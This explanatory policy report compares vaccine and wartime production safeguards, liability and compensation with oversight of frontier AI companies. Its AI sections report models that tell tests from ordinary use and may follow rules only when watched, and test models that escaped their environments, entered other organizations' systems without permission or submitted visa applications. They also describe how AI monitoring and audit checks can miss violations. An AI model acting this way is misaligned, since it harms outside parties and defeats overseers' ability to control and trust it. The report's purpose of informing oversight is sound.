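The most important safeguard in 2021 was the FDA's power to approve each factory separately. The agency had authorized Johnson & Johnson's vaccine in February without clearing the Baltimore plant to supply it. The plant could manufacture at its customers' and the government's financial risk, but its output had to wait for FDA clearance. Misleading the inspectors therefore did not put any of the plant's vaccine on the market. In 1955 federal scientists also had to release each lot, but they relied on the manufacturer's protocols and approved Cutter's first lots within a day of licensing the company.

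Johnson & Johnson's tests also mattered. The company wanted the doses, so it had some stake in the schedule, but it did not run the Baltimore plant and its name would be on the vaccine. Cutter made, tested and sold its own vaccine, and once the trial ended, nobody outside the company had to repeat its tests.

The FDA also had an easier problem than regulators did in 1955. A foreign virus that has multiplied in a tank is easier to detect than a few live polio particles among millions of dead ones. The United States had two other authorized vaccines, so it could wait. A mistake would probably also have been less deadly than in 1955, because Britain and other countries were already giving people AstraZeneca's vaccine, although nobody had tested the mixture.

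Plant inspections did not prevent either failure. The government's general inspection of Cutter's factory before licensing its vaccine did not uncover the company's failed lots. In Baltimore, auditors found weaknesses, but production went ahead. Inspectors see a plant for a few days, often after managers have had time to prepare, so they depend on honest records for the rest of the year.

Managers at both factories knew more about their failures than they told the government. Both factories also discarded a great deal of bad material. Rejecting a bad lot protects patients, but when a third of lots fail, the process is out of control, and some bad lots will probably pass. Regulators therefore need to see the rejected lots as well as the ones a company wants to sell. The government learned this in 1955, but a rule requiring companies to report failures works only if they follow it.

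The Baltimore plant resumed production after its shutdown, once Emergent had supposedly corrected its problems, but between August 2021 and February 2022 it made material for another 135 million doses that failed to meet quality standards. The Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis (2022) put the total loss at more than 525 million doses, well above the 300 million that Operation Warp Speed originally set out to deliver.

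## Who paid when a rushed product did harm?

Emergent's discarded vaccine cost the government money, but there is no sign that it hurt anybody. Companies that the government asks to hurry usually want a promise that they won't have to pay for the care and lost wages of people their products injure.

Manufacturers have reason to worry about being sued over a rushed product. A company normally limits its risk by testing a product for years, buying insurance and charging enough to cover an occasional claim. In an emergency it has less time to test, insurers have no past claims to base a premium on, and the government may pay little more than cost. A national vaccination campaign also reaches so many people that thousands will fall ill soon afterwards by coincidence, and some of them will sue.

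### Indemnity, immunity and compensation funds

An indemnity is a promise, usually by the government, to cover a company's losses from claims of harm. Injured people can still sue the company, and its records can still come out in court, but taxpayers pay the damages. Immunity blocks the lawsuit, which saves the company its legal costs as well as the damages, and injured people get nothing unless the law gives them another way to claim.

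Injured people can collect from a compensation fund without proving that anyone was at fault. If taxpayers finance the fund, the company loses nothing when its product hurts someone. A flat tax on each dose makes the industry pay instead, but it charges careful and careless companies the same rate.

Suppose a $1 million test would cut the chance of a $100 million injury bill from 3 percent to 1 percent. The test would reduce the expected bill by $2 million, so a company that has to pay the bill should run it. With full indemnity or immunity, the company saves nothing by testing. Many indemnities therefore exclude negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. That exclusion works only if someone finds out that the company skipped the test and a court would call skipping it negligent.

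### Why insurers refused to cover the swine flu vaccine

The main history of the 1976 swine flu program is Neustadt and Fineberg's *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), which the next health secretary, Joseph Califano, commissioned. After the soldier's death at Fort Dix, the Army estimated that the virus might have reached up to 500 recruits, according to the National Academies' *Swine Flu Chronology January 1976–March 1977*. On 13 March David Sencer, who ran the Center for Disease Control (CDC), recommended vaccinating all Americans. On 24 March President Ford met a panel of experts, including the polio researchers Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, and announced the plan on television.

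Neustadt and Fineberg argue that Sencer's memo tied together two decisions with different deadlines. Manufacturers had to start soon to have the vaccine ready for flu season, but the government could have waited to decide whether to give it to everyone until it knew more about how the disease was spreading. In May, Sabin proposed that the government store the vaccine until a new outbreak, but CDC's advisers had already rejected that idea.

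Vaccine companies had been especially nervous about lawsuits since 1974, when a federal appeals court upheld a $200,000 award against Wyeth. A baby in Texas had developed polio after taking the company's vaccine. Experts testified that a naturally occurring virus had probably caused the illness. Wyeth had packed a warning with the vaccine, but the court held that the company should have made sure the warning reached the family. The National Research Council's *Vaccine Supply and Innovation* (1985) suggests that a skeptical lawyer could have concluded from such rulings that "manufacturers are going to pay, one way or the other."

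On 8 April 1976 an insurer warned Merck that from July it would not cover claims over the swine flu vaccine. The other three manufacturers soon received similar warnings. According to Neustadt and Fineberg, the insurers feared the cost of defending the companies against many groundless suits, a cost nobody knew how to estimate, more than they feared large awards. Before June, health officials dealt only with the manufacturers, not directly with the insurers.

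In late May, Merrell, which was supposed to make a quarter of the vaccine, refused to continue without an indemnity for everything except its own negligence. The administration reluctantly sent Congress a bill, but a House subcommittee shelved it. One member, Henry Waxman, asked whether insurers were using the threat of a pandemic to "blackmail" people into paying higher premiums.

The companies would not bottle their vaccine. By late July about 100 million doses were sitting in vats, and Merrell had stopped production. Under pressure from Congress, insurers drew up a plan to share the risk, but they could not find anyone to cover losses above $12.5 million per manufacturer.

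The deadlock gave the government time to reconsider, and there was reason to, because no new cases of swine flu had appeared anywhere for months. On 19 July Ford asked whether anything had changed. Theodore Cooper, the assistant health secretary, replied that a pandemic was still possible and its probability unknown. This was accurate but not very useful, because nobody had ever estimated the probability, so there was no estimate to lower after months without a case.

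### Congress makes the government the defendant

In early August newspapers reported that a mysterious lung disease was killing people who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia. For four days swine flu was a possible cause. CDC ruled it out on 5 August, but by then a new liability bill was moving through Congress. Both houses passed the bill on 10 August, though House members did not have copies of it, according to Neustadt and Fineberg's chapter *Legislation*. Ford signed it on 12 August.

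Under the new law, people injured by the vaccine had to claim against the federal government instead of the manufacturer or the clinic. A judge would hear their cases without a jury. *Mass Immunization Liability*, a law review article, explains that the government could recover what it paid from any participant whose negligence or breach of contract had caused the injury.

The manufacturers therefore still had a reason to be careful, at least on paper. The need for care had become clear in June, when officials announced that Parke-Davis had used the wrong virus in 2 million doses. The company suggested that CDC might have supplied the wrong strain, while CDC insisted that Parke-Davis had been negligent and should not be paid.

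But the government weakened that reason by paying for the manufacturers' insurance. The manufacturers bought $230 million of liability coverage, according to GAO's *Updated Audit of Selected Aspects of the Swine Flu Program*. The government treated the insurance as a production cost and funded the first $10 million of coverage, which the companies would otherwise have had to cover themselves. The insurers collected $8.65 million in premiums, and GAO warned in 1977 that they might keep nearly all of it as profit, since most claims would now go to the government.

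### How doctors found the Guillain-Barré cases

Vaccination began on 1 October. Ten days later three elderly people in Pittsburgh died shortly after getting shots at the same clinic, and nine states suspended vaccination. Tests found nothing wrong with the vaccine. The CDC pointed out that about 10 to 12 of every 100,000 people in their early seventies die each day, so some were bound to die soon after a shot. Within days the states had resumed vaccinating or promised to.

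A more serious alarm came in November, when a Minnesota doctor reported that a vaccinated patient had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, the paralyzing illness that ended the program. The doctor had just heard about this possible side effect on a tape made for family physicians. Denton Peterson, the state's immunization officer, called CDC, where a doctor showed no interest in a single case. Peterson searched the medical literature and found earlier reports. Within a week Minnesota had three more cases, one fatal, and Alabama reported three.

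CDC now took the problem seriously and surveyed neurologists in eleven states. By 14 December it had 54 cases, and 30 of those patients had received the vaccine in the month before their symptoms began. Some experts still doubted that the vaccine was responsible. But people had to sign a consent form explaining the risks, and officials had not yet measured this one, so they decided to stop vaccinating while they investigated. On 16 December Sencer telephoned Cooper, who was at the White House. Cooper went to see Ford and announced the suspension that afternoon.

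More than 40 million people had received the vaccine in eleven weeks. CDC's data soon suggested that it had caused about one case of Guillain-Barré syndrome for every 105,000 people vaccinated and one death for every 2 million. That implies roughly 380 cases and 20 deaths. The field trials were planned for 3,000 volunteers, so they had only about a 3 percent chance of including a case. A later study put the risk at about half the original estimate.

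Monitoring worked well here, with only about a month between the first Minnesota report and the national halt. It was also lucky that Peterson kept asking after CDC had shown no interest. Stopping was easy for Ford because there was no pandemic. If swine flu had been killing people that winter, a risk of 1 in 105,000 would have been worth taking for most people.

### What the government paid

People filed almost 4,000 claims and 1,000 lawsuits over the swine flu vaccine, according to GAO's *Processing of Claims Resulting From the Swine Flu Program*. By December 1978, claimants had asked for about $3.16 billion, and the government had paid 11 of them a total of $36,600.

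That June, Califano had announced that people with Guillain-Barré syndrome would have to prove only that the vaccine had caused their illness, not that anyone had been negligent. One of his reasons was that the consent form had not mentioned the syndrome. The Justice Department accepted that the vaccine was the cause if symptoms had begun within ten weeks of vaccination. By December 1983 the government had paid more than $73 million, according to the National Research Council.

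This was less than $2 for each person vaccinated, but the vaccine had cost well under a dollar a dose. The law also barred manufacturers from profiting on it, so they could not have absorbed the cost. Their refusal to bottle the vaccine was therefore more than a bargaining tactic, even though nobody knew about the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome at the time.

The insurers greatly overestimated the number of claims, with some imagining millions. But they were right that many claims would be weak and that courts would be unpredictable. Judges rejected almost all the suits over other illnesses or over paralysis that began more than ten weeks after vaccination. Yet one woman won $324,000 after doctors diagnosed her six months after her shot. Her case relied on a biochemist whose theory several other courts had found unconvincing.

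### Immunity for COVID-19 vaccines

In 2005 Congress gave companies broader protection in the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act. Once the health secretary has declared that the act covers an emergency vaccine or drug, people injured by that product generally cannot sue its manufacturer. They can sue only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which is much harder to prove than negligence. If the FDA regulates the conduct, the government must also have taken enforcement action against the company first. A company that is merely careless is therefore not liable for damages, even to the government.

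The secretary made such a declaration for COVID-19 in March 2020. The immunity was still in place in July 2026, when the health department moved to end its emergency use declarations, as Kyrylenko reported in *Kennedy Ends Covid EUA Declarations, but PREP Act Shield Remains* (2026).

Injured people can apply instead to the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program. The Congressional Research Service's *Compensation for COVID-19 Vaccine Injuries* contrasts it with the older National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which covers most routine vaccines. Neither program requires proof of fault, and the federal Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA) helps run both. The figures below come from HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) and *Data & Statistics* (2026).

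| | Countermeasures program, COVID-19 claims to 1 June 2026 | Ordinary vaccine program, 1988 to 1 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims filed | 14,152 | 30,096 |
| Claims decided | 7,407 | 26,670 |
| Decided in the claimant's favor | 109 (1.5 percent) | 13,310 (50 percent) |
| Payments made | 60 | 13,283 |

About three quarters of the rejected COVID-19 claims failed because people missed the one-year deadline or did not send medical records. About 7 percent of the claims that officials decided on the medical evidence succeeded. Many illnesses after a vaccination are coincidental, so the rejections do not mean that officials turned away thousands of people with good cases.

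But the COVID-19 claimants also face harder rules. They need "compelling, reliable, valid" evidence that the product directly caused their injury. In the ordinary program, claimants need to show only that the vaccine more likely than not caused it, and they don't have to prove causation if their injury is listed in an official table. HRSA's *CICP Fact Sheet* states that no such table exists yet for COVID-19 products. Unlike the countermeasures program, the ordinary program also gives claimants a hearing in court and often pays their lawyers even when they lose.

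The payments differ just as much. The ordinary program has paid successful claimants an average of about $378,000. The countermeasures program covers medical costs and lost income that no insurer or other program has paid, and provides a death benefit to some survivors, but it pays nothing for pain and suffering. One person who developed Guillain-Barré syndrome after a 2009 flu vaccine received $30.93, according to HRSA (2025). By June 2024 the program had paid only about $400,000 for COVID-19 injuries, GAO reported.

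The program was also badly unprepared. It had eight employees in 2021 and 89 by 2024, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *US reports 27-fold increase in vaccine injury claims during pandemic*. People whose claims were rejected as ineligible waited an average of 14 months for a decision. In May 2026, the ordinary program still did not cover COVID-19 vaccines, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

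### Payments that came years later

Cutter had no legal immunity when its polio vaccine paralyzed children in 1955. In January 1958 a California jury found that the company had not been negligent but awarded $147,300 to the families of two children. The judge had instructed jurors that selling a vaccine that contained live virus broke an implied promise that the product was fit to use. An appeals court upheld the verdict in 1960, and Cutter and its insurers settled other claims for about $3 million.

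Shipyard workers with asbestos disease waited much longer for compensation. Workers' compensation laws generally prevented them from suing their employers, so they sued the companies that had made the insulation. Their first major victory came in 1973, about thirty years after the wartime shipbuilding boom, when a federal appeals court upheld an award against several manufacturers in the case of Clarence Borel, an insulation worker who had started in the trade in 1936 and died before the ruling.

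The RAND Corporation estimated that by the end of 2002, about 730,000 people from all industries had filed asbestos claims, and companies and insurers had spent about $70 billion. Claimants received less than half of that money, and the rest went to legal fees and other expenses. The government had chosen asbestos for its warships, but the manufacturers largely failed to make it share the cost.

Nuclear weapons workers had to wait for Congress to compensate them. The government had indemnified the contractors that ran its plants, and for decades it helped them fight their workers' claims. In October 2000, about 57 years after the first plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford began operating, Congress created a compensation program. It offered $150,000 and medical care to workers with certain illnesses, including cancers that radiation had probably caused, and survivors could claim if the worker had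 died. The program has since paid more than $20 billion.

Many workers could not show how much radiation they had received, because the records were missing or unreliable. Congress let officials place such workers in special groups, whose members can receive payment for any of 22 cancers without proving their dose. This was fair, since the plants had been responsible for keeping the records. New Mexico residents exposed to fallout from the Trinity test waited even longer. Congress first offered them payments in July 2025, 80 years after the explosion.

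### Does legal protection make companies careless?

In 1976, manufacturers had already made much of the vaccine but refused to bottle it without liability protection, which is good evidence that some companies will not join an emergency program without it. But Merrell had asked for protection only from claims that did not involve its own negligence, and all four companies took part under a law that let the government recover money from negligent manufacturers. They needed protection from unforeseeable side effects and legal bills, which is much less than the PREP Act provides. Nobody knows whether vaccine companies would have accepted a similar arrangement in 2020, because they already had legal immunity.

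Some officials doubted even the narrower case for protection. In Neustadt and Fineberg's chapter *Liability*, one opponent of indemnity recalls that companies had long been leaving the vaccine business for reasons unrelated to lawsuits. Those reasons may explain the long decline, but not why insurers and manufacturers all balked at the same vaccine in the same summer.

There is less evidence that immunity makes companies careless. Emergent had legal protection and ran a badly managed plant, but Cutter had none and shipped vaccine containing live virus. Managers at both companies had other strong reasons to avoid a disaster. Liability would probably not have prevented the Guillain-Barré cases either, since nobody has traced them to a manufacturing mistake.

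The threat of a lawsuit should do the most good when an injury appears quickly and people can trace it to a company that is still able to pay. The Cutter cases met these conditions. A shipyard manager in 1944 had little reason to worry about a court ruling in 1973, and the law also shielded the shipyard. For slow diseases, changing the rules on lawsuits would have done much less for workers than enforcing the limits on dust and radiation.

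Lawsuits can also uncover information. Asbestos claimants obtained letters from the 1930s in which company executives discussed keeping the danger quiet. When immunity blocks lawsuits, the public has to rely on regulators and Congress to investigate, as House committees did at Emergent.

The government can protect companies and injured people while still giving companies a reason to be careful. A fund could pay injured people promptly without proof of fault, and the government could then recover the money from any company that had been negligent. The 1976 law came fairly close to this, but the government removed much of the incentive to be careful when it agreed to pay for the manufacturers' insurance.

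## What would carry over to a state-coordinated frontier AI consortium?

In 1976, vaccine makers would not bottle their product until Congress protected them from lawsuits. American AI companies have made no such deal. They build frontier models largely with private money and choose their own release dates. As of December 2026, no federal law requires outside approval of their models. No American consortium builds frontier AI under government direction, but the companies have several looser arrangements with the government, most less than a year old.

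### A consortium that pools tools

The nearest thing to a state-coordinated frontier AI consortium is the Genesis Mission Consortium, which dates from February 2026 and supports a Department of Energy program to speed up science with AI. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that eleven partners have committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits. Nvidia promised $1 billion of this, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million.

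As in SEMATECH, rival companies contribute to the consortium alongside the government. But SEMATECH's members ran its board and wanted the results for their own factories, while the Genesis partners supply tools for a national research platform and still develop their frontier models separately. The consortium therefore has no model releases for an inspector to block.

SEMATECH is more relevant to what the consortium might do next. The consortium's members could agree on security requirements for chips and data centers, much as SEMATECH's members agreed on what to ask of equipment suppliers. But SEMATECH took up chemical safety seriously only after Congress pressed it to, and the Genesis partners likewise joined for reasons other than safety.

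### Classified tests that companies may decline

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It requires officials to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps protect government networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." A company may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order does not authorize mandatory licensing.

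Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials finished the framework for these tests by their August deadline but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the framework a de facto licensing system. The order rules out a formal license, but the framework could still work like one because a company that wants federal contracts and goodwill may find a voluntary request hard to refuse. When officials block a model informally, however, outsiders can't tell whether they did so for safety or another reason.

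The closest historical match is the Manhattan Project's radiation limits, which insiders set, applied and reviewed in secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly criticizes the order because the NSA's director both helps set the threshold and decides which models meet it, and no outside expert is in a position to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models. These centers have secure buildings and don't depend on AI companies for money, but they do depend on the Defense Department, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government.

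The NSA is in a better position than General Groves was, because it doesn't build the models and has no release date to meet. But it has an interest in breaking into foreign computers, so it may value the same abilities it is supposed to treat as a danger. Because the classified test covers only cyber capabilities, a model could do poorly on it and still be dangerous in another way, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon.

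The Commerce Department has a separate testing program. In May it signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

### The White House accord

On 29 September the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that the companies accepted:

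- internal controls on a model's capabilities and behavior during training and use
- an internal team to check that those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

The accord created no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the accord only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

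In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that they set no date for the auditors to finish. The auditors may arrive a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. They could use that month to help write the standards, but then they would be checking compliance with rules they had helped design.

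In practice, the accord is closer to the Army's "A" rating at Lockland, which made the company chiefly responsible for its own inspection, than to the pledge that nine vaccine companies signed in September 2020. The accord resembles the pledge in form, but it lets the AI companies write the standards they promise to meet, whereas the vaccine companies promised to satisfy a regulator. The accord's external auditor is similar to the American Bureau of Shipping, but it can only report bad work, whereas the Bureau's surveyors could reject it.

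Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create their own standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Industry standards can work, as the safety guideline for chipmaking equipment did when buyers wrote it into their contracts. AI customers could do the same, but people who never bought the model can't protect themselves this way.

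### The Super Intelligence Force

The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is following up on the accord. It adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that members did not discuss new laws or rules at the first meeting. One of the vice chairs is building a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents.

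The War Production Board also coordinated rival companies from Washington, but it could seize property and force them to accept orders. The task force has mostly issued warnings, including one that it would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents.

The consortium's reporting system would have more in common with the monitoring of vaccine side effects. In 1976, a Minnesota doctor with no stake in the swine flu program reported the state's first Guillain-Barré case. But when an AI model misbehaves inside a company's test environment, the company may be the only witness, and it has reasons to keep quiet. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A reporting system that relies only on management would miss such warnings. The Truman Committee learned about Lockland because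 individual inspectors could write to it.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, already has some of these features. It requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state and protects employees who report serious dangers. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out the law will affect AI policy well beyond the state.

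One of those choices is what to count as an incident. Four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, there was still no settled definition of which attacks companies had to report, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

### Assessors inside the companies

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. In *An update on independent evaluators*, the company compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

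These assessors resemble the Army inspectors stationed at Lockland. Wright Aeronautical withheld its precision instruments from the inspectors, and the Army transferred some who objected too often. METR's staff can see more than those inspectors could, and their employer is not responsible for delivering a product. But the AI assessors can only publish what they find, whereas an Army inspector could reject a part, even if the company won its appeal. The comparison with bank examiners is also imperfect, because they work for a regulator that can punish the bank, and the bank can't ask them to leave.

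METR has already shown that it will criticize a company that gives it access. In October it reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples left out of the public version of the report.

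The Navy's 1946 asbestos survey reached a reassuring result because most of the workers were too new to have fallen ill, so the result could not be expected to last. METR, unlike the Navy survey, stated plainly that if a model is safe because its abilities are limited, a finding of low risk may not hold for the next model.

### The bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills or drafts that would let the government block a dangerous model. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Under both bills, independent organizations would do the testing.

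The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican, goes further. The government would set the standards and place its own evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. The Commerce secretary could block a release, and the regulator could limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. Developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions that harmed third parties, nearly the opposite of the immunity Congress gave vaccine makers. Violations would also bring civil penalties, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a press release from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' office.

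The draft SAFE AI Act closely resembles the system the government built after the Cutter outbreak, when it made its vaccine requirements binding and assigned a scientist to each manufacturer's plant. Officials made those changes within months in 1955 because children had been paralyzed. Most of the act would take effect 18 months after passage, although the secretary's emergency power to halt a model would begin almost immediately. That power matters more in the short run, but using it well would require evidence that the evaluators had not yet begun to collect.

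OpenAI has proposed making testing by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) mandatory before a model's release. But the Institute for Security and Technology notes that CAISI could not block a model under this proposal, and that a company could release it anyway if the tests ran past a deadline. If ten models arrived in a quarter and CAISI had the staff to finish testing only four, the other six could be released without a completed test. The FDA faced no such deadline when it reviewed COVID-19 vaccines, and doses could not be distributed until it authorized them.

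Anthropic circulated a draft bill that leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups had written to Senate leaders asking for binding standards and mandatory independent audits.

| Arrangement | Who sets the standard | Who checks | Who can stop a release |
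|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | NSA director and other officials | Federal agencies, if the company agrees | The company, at least formally |
| White House accord | Each company | Its own team and an auditor it hires | The company |
| Embedded assessors | The company | METR and other outside groups | The company |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | No binding federal standard | Independent organizations | The government |
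| MONITOR Act (bill) | A new regulator | Independent organizations | The regulator |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | A new regulator | Government evaluators | The Commerce secretary |

In every arrangement now in force, the last column names the company.

### Proposals for a central project

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental tasks. It wanted the government to offer multiyear contracts to AI, cloud and data center companies and give their supplies the highest defense priority rating.

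Those are the standard tools of an emergency production program, but they would give the government less control than they did in 1942. The Army paid for the whole atomic bomb project, which cost about $2 billion at the time, or more than $30 billion in today's money. In September 2026, OpenAI alone was reportedly seeking at least that much from private investors, according to Basu. A company with other sources of money can turn down a contract if it dislikes the safety conditions.

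Secrecy would also be harder to justify than it was for the Manhattan Project, which hid a weapon that nobody else was known to have. The project's secrecy rules kept workers at Oak Ridge from understanding a danger in their own plant. A secret AI project would cut itself off from the outside researchers who now find many of the faults in public models. Some secrecy would still make sense for the models themselves, because rivals can study and copy public models more easily, but there is much less reason to keep the safety rules secret.

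Rebecca Gibbons, among others, has criticized such historical analogies. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a Manhattan Project for AI would provoke rival countries to sabotage it or start their own. The original project did not provoke Germany in this way during the war, because Germany did not know how far it had progressed. The Soviet Union did know, but it was an ally and responded by starting its own program.

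Others have called for an "Operation Warp Speed for AI." Warp Speed had a clear goal, a vaccine that prevented COVID-19, and a regulator that could reject the result, but AI has neither. A program that copied Warp Speed's contracts without an equivalent of the FDA would create the same pressure for speed with no regulator to withstand it. The model fits better if the government uses it to fund safety work. It could pay several teams at once to develop ways of monitoring AI agents or securing data centers, and accept that some would fail. The teams would need truly different methods, since six versions of the same idea can all fail together.

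An allied public-private partnership would include other governments as well as companies, and those governments could provide a second opinion. When AstraZeneca paused its vaccine trials in 2020, British and American regulators judged the evidence separately, and neither could overrule the other. But allies can check a model only if they have access to it, and Conner lists sharing models with foreign governments among the matters the unpublished American framework leaves unclear.

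The designers of a central project could write safety into its charter, and Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse has proposed seven safety features for such a project. During the Manhattan Project, the doctors at Los Alamos gave sound advice about the Trinity crater, but people kept visiting it. That record suggests that a charter's safety features will be weak unless someone who does not answer to the project's director can enforce them.

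A central project would also leave fewer outsiders able to judge its work. Competing companies sometimes find each other's mistakes, and an engineer who disagrees with one can move to another. The Manhattan Project physicists who checked whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere got the right answer, but everyone qualified to do the calculation already worked for the project. Putting the country's best AI researchers under a single employer would create the same problem.

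### How AI differs from engines and vaccines

An inspector at Lockland could compare a gear with its blueprint, but AI has no agreed measure of a defect. A model may produce the same output when it helps a bank find a flaw in the bank's software as when it helps a thief find that flaw, so whether the behavior is a fault depends on who is using the model and why.

Sampling is also less informative for AI models. Testing a random sample of shells helps inspectors estimate the quality of the rest of the lot because the sampled shells are typical of it, but nobody can draw a random sample of the requests a model will receive next year. Researchers have also found that some models can distinguish tests from ordinary use. Unlike a gear, which has the same hardness whether or not anyone measures it, a model may follow the rules during a test and break them afterwards.

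Checking models only at release is too late, because some have already caused harm before then. Mascellino reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models got onto the internet from test environments and entered other organizations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta disclosed incidents in which models under test reached beyond their test environments. The Super Intelligence Force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. In this respect an AI laboratory is more like an explosives plant or Hanford than a vaccine factory, because the work itself could hurt people outside. Explosives plants and Hanford needed rules for running the plant as well as for the product. Of the three bills, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to covering the work inside the laboratory, since its evaluators would test models before companies used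 them internally.

A recall may also be impossible. Cutter recalled its vaccine quickly, but too late for the people who had already received it and those who caught the virus from them. If a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) or a thief steals them, anyone who has a copy can make more. A company that runs a model only on its own servers is in a much better position than Cutter was, because it can switch the model off for everyone at once. Regulators could reasonably ask for more evidence of safety before a company publishes weights than before it offers the same model as a service.

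Much of the expertise needed to check AI sits in the companies being checked. This was partly true of vaccines, but the Laboratory of Biologics Control could grow the same virus in its own tissue cultures. A government evaluator may need the company's computers, tools and staff to run a serious test, and the company can offer that evaluator a much better salary. But OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* points out that the government also has classified intelligence and expertise in weapons defense that no company can replicate. A company may be unable to judge how much its model would help someone build a chemical weapon, while the government may be unable to uncover everything the model can do. A good test would need both kinds of expertise, which is a reason to have evaluators who work inside companies but are paid by someone else.

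Finally, AI competition has no obvious end comparable to Japan's surrender, since each new model gives rivals a reason to build another. The War Production Board closed within months of that surrender, and after the Atomic Energy Commission took over from the Army, its advisers said that wartime risks were no longer justified. Without such an end, an exception that officials make for one urgent AI release could become normal practice. Congress could guard against this by making emergency powers and exemptions lapse unless it renews them. SEMATECH needed a new federal grant every year, which gave outsiders a regular chance to ask for changes.

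### Where AI is easier to check

A company that copies a model's weights gets exactly the model it tested, whereas Cutter made both safe and contaminated vaccine lots from the same recipe. Copies of a model can still behave differently, because companies change the instructions, tools and safety filters around them. Inspectors would therefore have to test the whole system that customers use and record which version they tested.

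Tests of AI models are also easier to repeat than tests of shells. Firing a shell destroyed it, and nobody could have fired 10,000 from every lot. An evaluator can give a model the same task 10,000 times with small changes and then have another laboratory try the task.

AI agents can also leave a complete record of their work, including every command they ran and every website they visited. Investigators at Lockland had to reconstruct events from memory and incomplete paperwork. But a company that keeps its own logs could alter them, as steel mills altered their test results, so an outside party should receive a copy as the agent works. No team of people can read millions of logs, so companies use other AI models to search them, and those models can miss things too.

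An auditor can measure how much a company's monitoring team misses by planting violations in the logs without telling the team and counting how many it finds. If the team finds only 50 of 100 planted violations, it is probably missing a large share of real ones. The Army could have done the same at Lockland by slipping gears it knew were bad into a batch.

### An AI version of the two-month rule

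An AI rule modeled on the FDA's two-month follow-up would require a company to let a limited group of customers use a finished model on real work before general release. The invented numbers below illustrate what such a rule could establish.

The regulator would first list the events that count as serious incidents. These might include entering a computer system without permission, switching off or evading monitoring, and giving someone working instructions for a weapon. The company's previous model would do a random share of the tasks, as the equivalent of a placebo group. An outside board would judge each suspected incident without knowing which model was involved.

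Suppose the new model completes 10,000 tasks a day for 30 days, or 300,000 in all, and the board finds no serious incident. As with rare vaccine reactions, the highest plausible rate is then about 3 divided by the number of tasks, or 1 in 100,000. If customers gave the model 10 million tasks a day after release, there could be up to 100 serious incidents a day.

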